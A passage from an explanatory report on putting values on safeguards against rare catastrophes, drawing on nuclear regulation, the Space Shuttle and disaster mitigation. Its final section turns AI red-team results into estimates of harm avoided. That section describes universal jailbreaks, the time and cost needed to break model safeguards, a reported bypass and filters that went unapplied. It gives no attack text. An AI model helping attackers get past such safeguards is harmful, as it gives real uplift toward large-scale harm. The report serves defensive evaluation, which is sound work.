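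At 4.75%, the weight is 0.0475, well above the 0.013 at which the ranking changes. B's benefit becomes about $3.9 million a year, while A's stays close to $0.5 million. The argument holds only if the capital requirement follows expected shortfall. If the lender set it by value at risk at the 95% level, B would save the company nothing in capital costs.

A third reason is survival. Deo and Murthy point out that judging by averages makes sense when similar chances are repeated many times, but an early run of unacceptable losses may make it hard to stay in business long enough for the average to matter. Expected shortfall is an imperfect guide to this danger. Suppose the company would fail if it lost more than $300 million in a year. A safeguard that halved the cost of the catastrophe would remove the danger, while one that halved its probability would only halve the danger. Yet the expected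 shortfall over the worst 5% of years is almost the same for both, at $51.8 million and $51.9 million. A company that aims to survive should look directly at the probability of a loss that would ruin it.

### The case for using the average alone

Some economists would set the weight on tail loss at zero for many organisations. In Mango's summary of the argument from finance theory, shareholders who own small pieces of many companies barely notice a catastrophe at one of them, so its managers should be as indifferent to that risk as the shareholders are. Mango replies that managers have no good way to tell which risks shareholders can diversify away. Shareholders also own the firm's future earnings growth, which a large loss can destroy, so they have a reason to want protection.

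The argument is stronger for governments. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1974, reprinted from 1970), Arrow and Lind ask whether public bodies should adjust for risk as private investors do. Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow Lind Theorem*, states their theorem as follows: under certain conditions, the social cost of a project's risk tends to zero as the population grows. The government can then judge projects by expected net benefit alone.

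If 50 million taxpayers shared the $500 million catastrophe, each would pay $10. A 1% chance of losing $10 costs ten cents on average, and hardly anyone would pay noticeably more than that to avoid it. Gallagher and Snow, in *Evaluating uncertain public projects*, stress the decisive point that the total cost of bearing the risk also shrinks as more people share it. For small risks, the extra amount a person would pay to avoid uncertainty is proportional to the square of her share of the loss. Doubling the number of taxpayers would therefore cut each person's extra payment to a quarter and the total extra payment to half.

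On this view, a government that bore the company's losses should rank A above B by benefit per dollar, and it would still buy both if it could afford them. But the theorem depends on the loss being shared. One of Rees's conditions is that the government first receives all the benefits and pays all the costs, then passes the net result on through taxes. If a flood ruins a few thousand families and nobody compensates them, their losses stay concentrated, however large the country is. A bigger population also doesn't reduce a harm that everyone suffers in full, such as dangerous air pollution. The case for using the average is therefore good for moderate financial losses to a large public budget, but weak for disasters that kill people or affect a whole society at once.

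### Why the tail is harder to simulate

About 100 of the company's 10,000 simulated years have catastrophes, and these years account for 98% of its expected shortfall. The standard error is about $10 million for expected shortfall and $0.5 million for expected annual loss. Each error is a similar percentage of its estimate, because catastrophes also cause most of the company's average loss. An organisation whose average loss comes mainly from frequent small losses could estimate that average well from a few thousand simulated years and still know little about its tail loss.

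The estimated effect of a safeguard also has sampling error. Even with shared random draws, the estimate that B lowers expected shortfall by $39.9 million has a standard error of about $6.3 million. If catastrophes were ten times rarer, B would prevent an average of about four in 10,000 years. Roughly one in fifty simulations of that length would then contain none of the catastrophes B prevents, and B would appear to have no value.

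Deo and Murthy explain that the number of samples needed to minimise expected shortfall grows in inverse proportion to the share of outcomes in the tail. They cite a study of investment portfolios by Caccioli, Kondor and Papp that defined the tail as the worst 2.5% of outcomes. With 100 stocks, an investor would need about 14 years of observations to get within 10% of the best portfolio's expected shortfall.

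Importance sampling reduces this problem by simulating rare events more often than they occur, then giving them less weight. The analyst could simulate the company's catastrophe with a probability of 50% instead of 1%. Each simulated year with a catastrophe would count as one-fiftieth of a year, and each year without one as 1.98 years, so the averages would still be correct. About 5,000 of the 10,000 years would contain a catastrophe. The standard error of expected shortfall would fall from about $10 million to $1 million. Without importance sampling, that reduction would take about 100 times as many simulated years. The standard error of B's effect would fall from $6.3 million to $0.8 million.

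This is easy when there is only one kind of catastrophe. When large losses can arise from many combinations of inputs, the analyst has to know which combinations to draw more often. Deo and Murthy describe one approach, which is to find the most likely ways for a large loss to happen and concentrate the draws around them. A safeguard can change which ways are most likely, so a sampling scheme that works well for the company without B may work poorly with it. In an earlier paper, *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (2021), Deo and Murthy automated the choice for models too complicated to analyse directly. Their method uses moderately rare losses to learn where the very rare ones lie.

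The tail is also very sensitive to the inputs. Mango simulated three loss distributions with the same average of $25,000 and slightly different spreads, using 10,000 trials for each. He measured how far the average of the worst 0.1% of outcomes lay above the overall average. This gap was 19% smaller for the narrowest distribution than for the middle one, and 16% larger for the widest. An exact calculation gives a difference of about 10% in each direction. The rest is noise, since only ten of the 10,000 trials fall in that part of the tail. More trials or importance sampling would reduce the noise, but the 10% difference would remain until someone learned which spread was right. Mango notes that organisations with limited loss records often face this much uncertainty about the spread.

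### Losses with no clear limit

So far the catastrophe has had a fixed cost. Suppose instead that the company has a 1% chance of losing at least $500 million a year, a 0.1% chance of losing at least $5 billion, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss ten times less likely. Each tenfold step then adds about $11.5 million to expected annual loss, so without a cap on losses, both expected loss and expected shortfall are infinite. If B still prevents 40% of catastrophes, it is worth $2 million a year when the analyst caps losses at $500 million, $6.6 million with a cap of $5 billion, and $11.2 million with a cap of $50 billion. A company can't lose more than it owns, but the harm to society may have no obvious cap.

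Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that tails can be dangerously heavy even when the underlying process seems to produce few extreme outcomes. His "dismal theorem" assumes that society must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate raises the probability assigned to extreme outcomes, so that it falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse. The value of an extra dollar to people in such a disaster rises much faster than the probability falls. As a result, the amount society should give up today for one certain unit of future consumption has no upper limit, unless the analyst assumes a limit to how bad things can get. The amount is then finite but depends heavily on the assumed limit, which nobody knows well.

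Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem requires both a very heavy tail and unlimited harm as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit Earth. He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. A safeguard's value depends on how much it reduces losses, and that reduction can be finite even if the total expected loss is not. For instance, if B prevented 40% of catastrophes costing up to $5 billion and none above that, it would be worth about $4.6 million a year, however far the loss curve extended.

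Weitzman's warning still applies to safeguards meant to prevent the worst outcomes. Nordhaus's example of building rules near an earthquake fault suggests a test for them. The analyst plans first for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then includes those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and checks whether the best distance from the fault stops changing. If a safeguard's value keeps rising as rarer events are included, the result depends largely on the probability cut-off, and the analyst should report the value at several cut-offs.

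## What happened in fields that have long valued safety measures this way?

US nuclear regulators have for decades put dollar values on safeguards against accidents that are very rare and very costly. They count only the average loss avoided and give no extra weight to tail losses.

### Reactor safeguards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, puts a dollar value on radiation exposure using the person-rem, a unit of dose added up over a population. If 1,000 people each receive one rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem. In 1995 the agency valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000. The NRC later explained that it had multiplied the value of a statistical life, then $3 million, by the estimated chance of a serious health effect per person-rem, 0.00073, and rounded the result to the nearest thousand dollars. The value of a statistical life is the total people would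 pay for many small cuts in risk that add up to one fewer expected death.

The NRC (2022) has since raised the figure to $5,200 in 2014 dollars, using a value of $9 million per statistical life. The same avoided dose is now valued at 2.6 times as much, partly because of inflation and not because reactors became more dangerous.

Operators have had to make this kind of calculation when they ask to run a reactor beyond its original licence. The NRC (2000) traced the requirement to a 1989 court decision, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, which led NRC staff to conclude that their reasons for skipping the analysis were legally insufficient. The resulting rule required each applicant to examine "severe accident mitigation alternatives", unless the staff had already considered them for that plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association, published the industry's guidance, *Severe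 Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis* (2005).

An operator can begin by calculating the most that any safety measure could be worth. The *Beaver Valley Power Station Units 1 & 2 License Renewal Application* puts the value of eliminating all risk of core damage at $5,120,856 over 20 years. The operator can reject any modification that costs more than this without estimating how much risk it would remove. The potentially worthwhile changes at Unit 1 included a revised emergency procedure and a mechanical device to close a safety valve that had stuck open. Existing equipment and procedures already covered many of the other candidates.

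The ceiling is low because an average multiplies the harm from an accident by its small probability. For example, a 1 in 30,000 yearly chance of $10 billion in harm is worth about $5 million over 20 years at a 3% discount rate. An operator who uses this screen will find cheap improvements but will never approve a $15 million modification, however well it works.

### The filtered-vent decision

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC considered a modification of about that price for 31 US reactors. Each had one of two designs of containment, the structure meant to hold radioactive material in if the core melts. Steam and gas can build up inside until the containment fails, so operators need vents to release the pressure. At Fukushima, the operators could not get the vents to work. A vent also lets out radioactive material unless a filter catches it.

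In March 2012 the agency ordered these plants to have reliable vents. NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, part of a paper the staff sent to the commissioners that November, considered two upgrades: a vent that would keep working after the core had melted, and the same vent with a filter.

With help from Sandia National Laboratories, the staff simulated a long loss of electrical power at a representative plant. They assumed that accidents in which the new vents would matter happen once in 50,000 reactor-years. Without an upgrade, the average dose to people within 50 miles was 10.2 person-rem per reactor per year. The unfiltered vent lowered it to 5.9, a saving of 4.3. The staff converted such savings into money with this formula, in which r is the yearly discount rate and T is the number of years the reactor has left:

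value of avoided dose = person-rem avoided per year × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

At a 3% discount rate with 25 years left, the discounting term is about 17.6, so the avoided dose is worth about $151,000 per reactor. Most of the vent's total benefit therefore came from other savings, such as avoided property damage.

The NRC staff's slides for the commissioners give the costs and benefits of the two upgrades for each plant. Subtracting one upgrade's figures from the other's gives the filter's added costs and benefits.

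| Per plant | Vent without filter | Vent with filter | Added by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million | $14.1 million |
| Benefit at one accident in 50,000 reactor-years | $0.9 million | $1.6 million | $0.7 million |
| Benefit at one accident in 5,000 reactor-years | $9.4 million | $16.5 million | $7.1 million |

At the assumed accident frequency, neither upgrade was worth its cost. The unfiltered vent returned 46 cents on the dollar and the filtered one 10 cents. If accidents were ten times as frequent, both would be worth their cost, but adding the filter would still cost twice what it saved, so the company running the plant would do better to leave it out.

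The dollar value placed on radiation exposure hardly affected the result. Even if the filtered vent had removed the entire dose, a value of $5,200 per person-rem would have added less than $0.6 million to its benefit. A modest weight on tail loss would not have justified the vent's cost either. If these accidents are the only losses counted, they all fall within the worst 5% of years, so each dollar of average loss avoided lowers the expected shortfall by $20. With the weight of 0.0475 taken from European insurance rules, the vent's benefit would rise to about $3.2 million, a fifth of its cost.

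The staff acknowledged that the quantified benefits did not exceed the costs, but still recommended the filters after taking account of benefits that are hard to price. The agency can consider such benefits, and it can also impose a measure without considering cost if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection.

One of the staff's reasons was that these containments are weak. An earlier study of one such plant had put the chance of containment failure after core damage at about 75%. A filter would also catch radioactive material reliably in any accident, while the amount retained by an unfiltered system would depend heavily on the details of the accident. Operators with a filter could vent early without fear of contaminating the surroundings, and early venting would lower the risk of a hydrogen explosion. Other countries had gone further than the United States. Of 44 boiling-water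 reactors abroad, 13 had working filtered vents and 25 more had commitments to install them. The staff also argued that the accident frequency was uncertain enough for the upgrades to be at least marginally worth their cost.

Not all of these reasons add to the calculation. The simulated doses already reflect the chance that the containment fails, so that chance is a separate reason for a filter mainly if the estimated chance of a core melt might be badly wrong. Easier evacuation and earlier venting are more likely to be additional benefits, but the staff did not say how many dollars they would have to be worth. The table implies at least $13.4 million per plant for the filter alone.

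On 19 March 2013, the commissioners told the staff to order vents that would work in a severe accident and to begin developing a rule on filtering strategies, according to NRC's *Compliance With Phase 2 of Order EA-13-109* (2015). They required the vent upgrade even though its calculated benefit was less than half its cost, but did not order the filter, whose calculated benefit was about a twentieth of its cost.

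### Gross disproportion in British law

A general rule in British safety law requires some measures that cost more than they save. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Following the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, this means they must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

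The Act doesn't specify what multiple counts as gross. If an employer uses three, a safeguard fails only if it costs more than three times the loss it avoids, so the lowest acceptable return on control falls from 0% to −67%. Suppose the $500 million catastrophe in the earlier example is an explosion that would kill workers and neighbours, and safeguard B costs $5 million a year instead of $1 million. B avoids $2 million in expected loss, so its net benefit is −$3 million and it fails an ordinary return test. But its cost is only 2.5 times its benefit, so the company has to buy it.

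Multiplying every benefit by the same number keeps the safeguards in the same order, but it affects when the company may stop buying them, because the company must buy every safeguard that passes, even after its planned budget runs out. The case for such a rule is strongest when the people in danger are not the ones who pay for protection, since without it an employer might undervalue their safety. But the rule can also make a company spend money on one safeguard when the same money would have prevented more harm elsewhere.

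A rule accepting safeguards that cost up to three times their benefit would have given the same result as the NRC's 2013 decision, although US rules contain no such limit. The unfiltered vent would have passed because it cost 2.2 times its benefit, while the filter would have failed because it cost about 20 times the benefit it added. If accidents were ten times as frequent, the filter would have passed too, so the result would have depended on an accident rate that nobody knew well.

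### The Space Shuttle's tiles

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA asked Paté-Cornell to analyse the risk of some part of the Shuttle. *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003) reports that she chose the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat during re-entry, and decided against the booster seals that had failed on *Challenger* because she expected NASA to work on those anyway. She and her student Paul Fischbeck delivered their report in December 1990.

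They divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each:

- that a tile would come off, because of a poor bond or a hit from debris
- that neighbouring tiles would then come off too
- that heat would burn through the gap
- that the burn-through would make a critical system underneath fail

Together these gave each zone's contribution to the risk of losing the Shuttle. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* reports that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, so on average each of them carried about 32 times as much risk as any other tile. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, so maintenance staff who went by temperature alone would have missed them.

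If every tile takes about as long to inspect, ranking tiles by risk also ranks them by return, because an hour spent on the riskiest tiles prevents the most expected loss. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended checking the bonds of those tiles and reinforcing the insulation on the external fuel tank and boosters, because pieces of insulation could break off at launch and hit the tiles. They calculated that these changes could cut the probability of an accident caused by the tiles by about 70%. Paté-Cornell puts that probability at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, a tenth of the total risk of losing a mission, so the changes would have lowered the total risk by about 7%.

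NASA followed some of this advice. The maintenance team at Kennedy Space Center in Florida used the ranking, and Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that managers there specially tested the most critical zones. Officials at Johnson Space Center in Houston decided that the study did not justify changing tile maintenance. In 2003 Paté-Cornell said she had been told that engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center had reinforced the insulation's attachment to the tank, but in 2025 she wrote that NASA had not made this improvement.

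In 2003 a piece of that insulation hit the left wing of the orbiter *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry, killing the crew. The study had identified the danger from falling insulation, but not which part it would break. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the insulation pierced the carbon material on the front edge of the wing, not the tiles. Attaching the insulation better would have protected both the tiles and the wing edge, but inspecting the tiles more closely would not have saved *Columbia*.

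Before the accident, one reviewer had rejected the study because it was not based on "data", by which he meant statistics on missions lost through tile failure. No mission had yet been lost that way, so Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had used information about the separate steps that could lead to such a loss. This is often the only option for a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

Paté-Cornell's later study of anaesthesia also pointed to risks that managers had been neglecting. In her model, routine problems such as distraction and incompetence contributed more to the risk than drug or alcohol abuse by anaesthetists, which was what worried hospitals most. The model estimated that periodic recertification would reduce a patient's risk of a severe accident by 23% to 29%, regular simulator training by 16% and shorter hours by 6%. It relied partly on expert opinion, and its estimate for training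 assumes that anaesthetists learn what they are taught.

### Four dollars saved for every dollar spent

Supporters of spending on protection against natural disasters often quote the same ratio of savings to spending. Tom Rooney, a congressman from Florida, said in 2011 that each dollar spent on mitigation saved four dollars in clean-up and rebuilding after storms. Robert Muir-Wood of the catastrophe-modelling firm RMS traced the figure to a 2005 study by the National Institute of Building Sciences for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

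That study covered three FEMA programmes between 1993 and 2003, whose projects included building flood walls, moving homes off flood plains and tightening building codes. The work cost $3.5 billion and was projected to save $14 billion, a return on control of 300%. The institute later raised its estimate for federal grants to about $6 saved per dollar.

Muir-Wood's main objection is that FEMA's experts had chosen these projects because they expected good returns. The ratio therefore reflects how well the experts chose, and is a poor guide to what another dollar would save. Suppose an agency pays for three projects that cost $1 million each and save $8 million, $3 million and $1 million. The average is $4 saved per dollar spent, but the third project only breaks even, and a fourth might lose money. A town considering a flood wall therefore needs an estimate for that wall rather than an average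 of past projects.

He also objects to how the study measured savings. Its analysts estimated what would have happened without each project, including losses that lay years in the future, and their detailed workbook is not available. They had little alternative to estimating, because disasters are too rare for a short record to show much. If a wall is built against a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that no such flood will happen in the wall's first ten years. Its recorded savings would then be zero, even if it was an excellent investment.

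Muir-Wood accepts that the study, taken at face value, shows that FEMA chose its projects well. That is too generous, because the $14 billion is a projection and can confirm those choices only if the models behind it were right.

### Did the predictions come true?

One way to test such models is to compare their predicted risks with what happened later. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used 30 years of experience to recalculate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage. Benjamin and colleagues report that the recalculated chance of losing the crew on the first flight was 1 in 12. Earlier analyses had given figures from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000.

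Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what engineers had learned from the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. This gave a rough estimate of the risk that a detailed analysis would have shown before either accident. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the actual risk was about five times that estimate. By the 87th flight, it was still about three times the estimate for that point.

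The recalculation also estimates how individual changes affected risk. The redesign after *Challenger* cut total risk by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulation, which unexpectedly led to more debris strikes and raised the risk by about 80%. These figures are model estimates, because two lost crews in 135 flights are too few to measure such changes directly.

Nuclear risk estimates have a similar record. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full analysis of its kind, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years in US reactors. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for all reactors, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been only about 4%. But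 the study covered US reactors, and only the Three Mile Island accident happened in the US.

The NRC staff used the same frequency, once in 5,000 reactor-years, as the higher value when they tested their estimate for the filtered vents. They attached no special importance to that number, but the worldwide record suggests that it was plausible. Even at that rate, the filter would have cost more than it saved.

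Benjamin and colleagues found that new systems tend to be riskier than analysts think, and that the gap shrinks with experience. The total risk of losing the vehicle was about ten times the risk from known causes for early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket had almost no gap, because its designers had replaced parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor. Across the launch systems they studied, the probability of loss typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each new problem.

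Multiplying a safeguard's value by such a factor doesn't necessarily correct it. Suppose the real chance of the company's $500 million catastrophe is 4% a year instead of 1%. If safeguard B prevents 40% of catastrophes whatever their cause, it avoids an expected $8 million a year instead of $2 million. But if the additional catastrophes have causes that the model left out and B doesn't address, B still avoids only $2 million a year.

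All these comparisons concern the level of risk. Checking a predicted saving is harder, because the losses a safeguard prevents never appear in the records. An analyst needs similar organisations with and without the safeguard, and enough years of data to detect a difference in their losses. For safeguard A, which cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million incident from 50% to 25%, about 55 company-years in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An insurer with about 100 similar clients could run that test in a year or two.

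For B, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.6%, each group would need about 7,800 company-years. The total, about 15,600, is slightly more than the years of operation the world's reactors had accumulated in half a century.

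## How can tests of an AI safeguard be turned into an estimate of harm avoided?

An AI developer can pay people to attack a safeguard and record how long they need to get past it, since it cannot wait centuries to find out whether the safeguard prevents catastrophes. Such tests measure hours of effort or the share of requests refused, not amounts of harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the missing step as choosing a measure of safeguard strength and deciding what value is good enough for a given level of risk.

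*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to turn safeguard tests into an estimate of harm avoided. Three of its six authors worked at a government institute that tests AI models. The paper's central idea is that a safeguard makes an attack take longer, and that more attackers give up as the work gets longer. It uses this idea in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It considers attackers who are novices, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

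### Timing the red team

To test the safeguards, specialists first choose a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need to cause a particular large-scale harm. A red team, a group employed to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the same model gives without safeguards. The developer plots how many requests each tester gets answered against the time spent, then combines and extends these curves.

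Some safeguards, such as account bans, need separate treatment. Testers would spend less time looking for weaknesses if the developer kept banning their accounts, so in the main test the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team measures how large the penalty should be.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try and how skilled they are. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a bonus for success and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. Testers should not own shares in the developer, because shareholders could profit from a safeguard that seemed strong. Skill made a large difference in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where searches guided by experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random searches did, on both of the models that had any. A universal jailbreak is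 a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests.

Real tests don't always measure time carefully. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as well as the unprotected model's answer, and an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of eight questions. The scoring is strict, but testers self-report their development time, which is the most important figure for Clymer and colleagues' method.

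### From delay to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues compare three situations: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and the same assistant with them ("post-mitigation"). R is the expected harm per year in each. Uplift, U, is the extra harm expected because the assistant is available:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

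p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), for every number of requests r

The table defines the symbols and gives each a value for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts a year | 10 |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | $100 million |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time t that attackers will spend | 30% persist for 10 days, 5% for 50 |
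| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | 0.2% on average |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant | 10% from day 10, zero before |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success with a safeguarded assistant | 10% from day 50, zero before |
| r | Number of harmful requests answered | 20 when the work is finished |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards | 2 |
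| E(r) | Total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | 40 days for 20 requests |

The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. It multiplies the chance that an attempt of a given length succeeds by the share of attempts that last that long, then adds up the results over all lengths. The last equation shifts the success curve to the right. Without safeguards, an attacker has r answers after r/Q days. Safeguards delay those answers, and the chance of success that comes with them, by E(r) days.

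In the example, the work takes 10 days without safeguards. The red team needed two days per request to get past the safeguards, which adds 40 days, for a total of 50.

- Without safeguards: 10 attempts × $100 million × 10% × 30% = $30 million a year
- With safeguards: 10 attempts × $100 million × 10% × 5% = $5 million a year

Some attackers would succeed without AI, causing $2 million of harm a year in the example. Uplift is therefore $28 million a year without safeguards and $3 million with them.

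The second equation corrects a misprint in Clymer and colleagues' paper, which has p_pre where its definitions and explanation require p_none. With the formula as printed, R_none would be $30 million and the uplift of the safeguarded assistant would be −$25 million, which would wrongly imply that releasing the assistant greatly reduced harm.

The safeguards avoid $25 million of expected harm a year. The $2 million baseline doesn't affect this figure, because it cancels when one uplift is subtracted from the other. The baseline does limit how much any safeguard can achieve, since an attacker who can't get help from the assistant can still try without it. The equations omit this limit, so if a perfect safeguard made E(r) infinite, R_post would fall to zero and uplift to −$2 million. An analyst can correct this by keeping p_post at or above p_none. The corrected figure for the example would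 lie between $5 million and $7 million, depending on how long the attackers who succeed without AI persist.

E(r) is a random variable, and its average alone can mislead. Suppose half the attackers got past the safeguards at once and the other half needed 80 days. The average delay would still be 40 days, but expected harm would be at least $15 million, because half the attackers would face no delay. A developer should therefore keep the full distribution of red-team times, as Clymer and colleagues do.

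### What counts as the baseline?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They argue that researchers should measure it with human users, because common safety tests examine the model alone.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run such a trial, described in its *Risk Report* (2026). Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Multiplying the example's $2 million baseline by 2.53, to get about $5 million, would wrongly treat a score for a written plan as a chance of success. Every participant's plan had critical failures, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to estimate from such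 results how much the model would help with a real project lasting months.

The baseline also changes as other tools improve. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after a report that someone had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including some from other companies, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, this bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

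This way of counting gives awkward results when several developers offer similar models. If a rival's assistant with no safeguards were freely available, R_none in the example would be $30 million. One developer's safeguards would then avoid nothing, because attackers would switch to the rival. Two careless developers could also each truthfully report an uplift of zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* therefore also considers the total risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

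### What a 40-fold improvement is worth

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The model in Clymer et al. shows that such an improvement may prevent little harm by itself.

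Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, it works for later requests too. If nobody fixes it, the safeguard delays the attacker by only seven hours, which adds about one working day to the example's ten. These estimates assume that the share of attackers still trying falls by about 4.4% every day, which fits both of the example's figures. Expected harm then falls only from $30 million to about $29 million. If the developer instead fixed every jailbreak within a day, attackers would need a new seven-hour search on each of the ten days, and expected harm would fall to about $20 million. The same test result is therefore worth about $1 million or $10 million a year, depending on how fast the developer fixes jailbreaks. Both figures assume that novices are as quick as the institute's experts, so they probably understate the benefit.

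Other tests measure strength in different units. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to pay to break a model's safeguards. Two of the four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be broken for under $300, or 1% of the maximum budget in Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice. The other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the testing, so breaking them would take more effort than the testers spent, but how much more is unknown.

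OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The miss rate, the share of harmful attempts that get through, fell from 41% to 8.5%. To estimate how long this would delay an attacker, an analyst would also need to know how long each attempt takes and how soon the developer would ban the account.

### When safeguards suddenly fail

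A safeguard that is strong at release may weaken afterwards, because many more people can then look for ways around it. Clymer and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how quickly harm would follow a complete failure.

The simulation spreads the start dates of attempts evenly over time, then picks a day on which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. Before that day, each attacker's chance of success rises along the slower curve for an assistant with safeguards. Afterwards, the chance continues from the level it has reached, but along the faster curve for an assistant without safeguards. Averaging many runs gives the expected harm per year at each date.

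With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold. That left enough time to respond, because they assumed the developer would strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access within one month of noticing the problem.

The margin depends on how long attackers need to finish the work. In the invented example, an attacker without safeguards to overcome needs only 10 days, and risk would rise from $5 million to $30 million a year within 10 days of the failure. A developer with a threshold of $10 million would be too late if it acted after a month. Clymer and colleagues recognise that their method doesn't suit harms that someone could cause within days, and leave these as an open problem.

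Response times in practice are a reason for caution, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* says that jailbreaks found privately took longer to fix than the company had hoped. A safeguard can also be missing without anyone having defeated it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against biological misuse did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. That gap was nearly four times as long as the three months in the simulation, and a red team testing the filters themselves would not have found it. Contractors differ from the anonymous novices in the simulation, so it is unclear how much risk the gap added.

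Restricting access can be quick. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic withdrew the two models from everyone in June 2026, when the government barred foreign nationals from using them. The company considered the reported bypass narrow, so the withdrawal may have been an expensive response to a small uplift.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. This is difficult for the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed.

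An AI assistant may attract attackers who would never have tried without one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the research group SaferAI, lets AI change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they cause. Suppose the assistant doubles attempts in the example from 10 to 20. Harm with safeguards is then $10 million, harm without the assistant is still $2 million, and uplift is $8 million. If a cautious developer enters 20 for a, the equations double the baseline too and give an uplift of only $6 million. Using a separate number of attempts for each situation avoids this error. A fixed number also leaves out the possibility that safeguards people know about might discourage some attackers from starting.

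Another assumption is that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Attackers can also fail because they lack practical skill, run out of money or get caught. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse operations that it detected and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this kind of disruption does more than delay an attacker by a few days. Clymer and colleagues convert account bans into lost time, which works if the attacker comes back but not if the police arrest them.

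Anthropic has also found, in limited testing, that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. If worse answers cut the chance of success in the example from 10% to 6%, expected harm with safeguards would fall from $5 million to $3 million. In both cases, counting only time makes safeguards look weaker than they are. But the error can go the other way. The equations use the same D with and without AI, so if an assistant helped attackers cause twice as much damage, they would leave out half of the harm.

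Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from making more than a fixed number a day. An attacker who meets resistance would more likely look elsewhere for part of the information. Suppose attackers in the example could find half of the 20 answers in other sources, taking half a day for each. The delay would shrink from 40 days to 25, and expected harm would nearly double to about $9.8 million.

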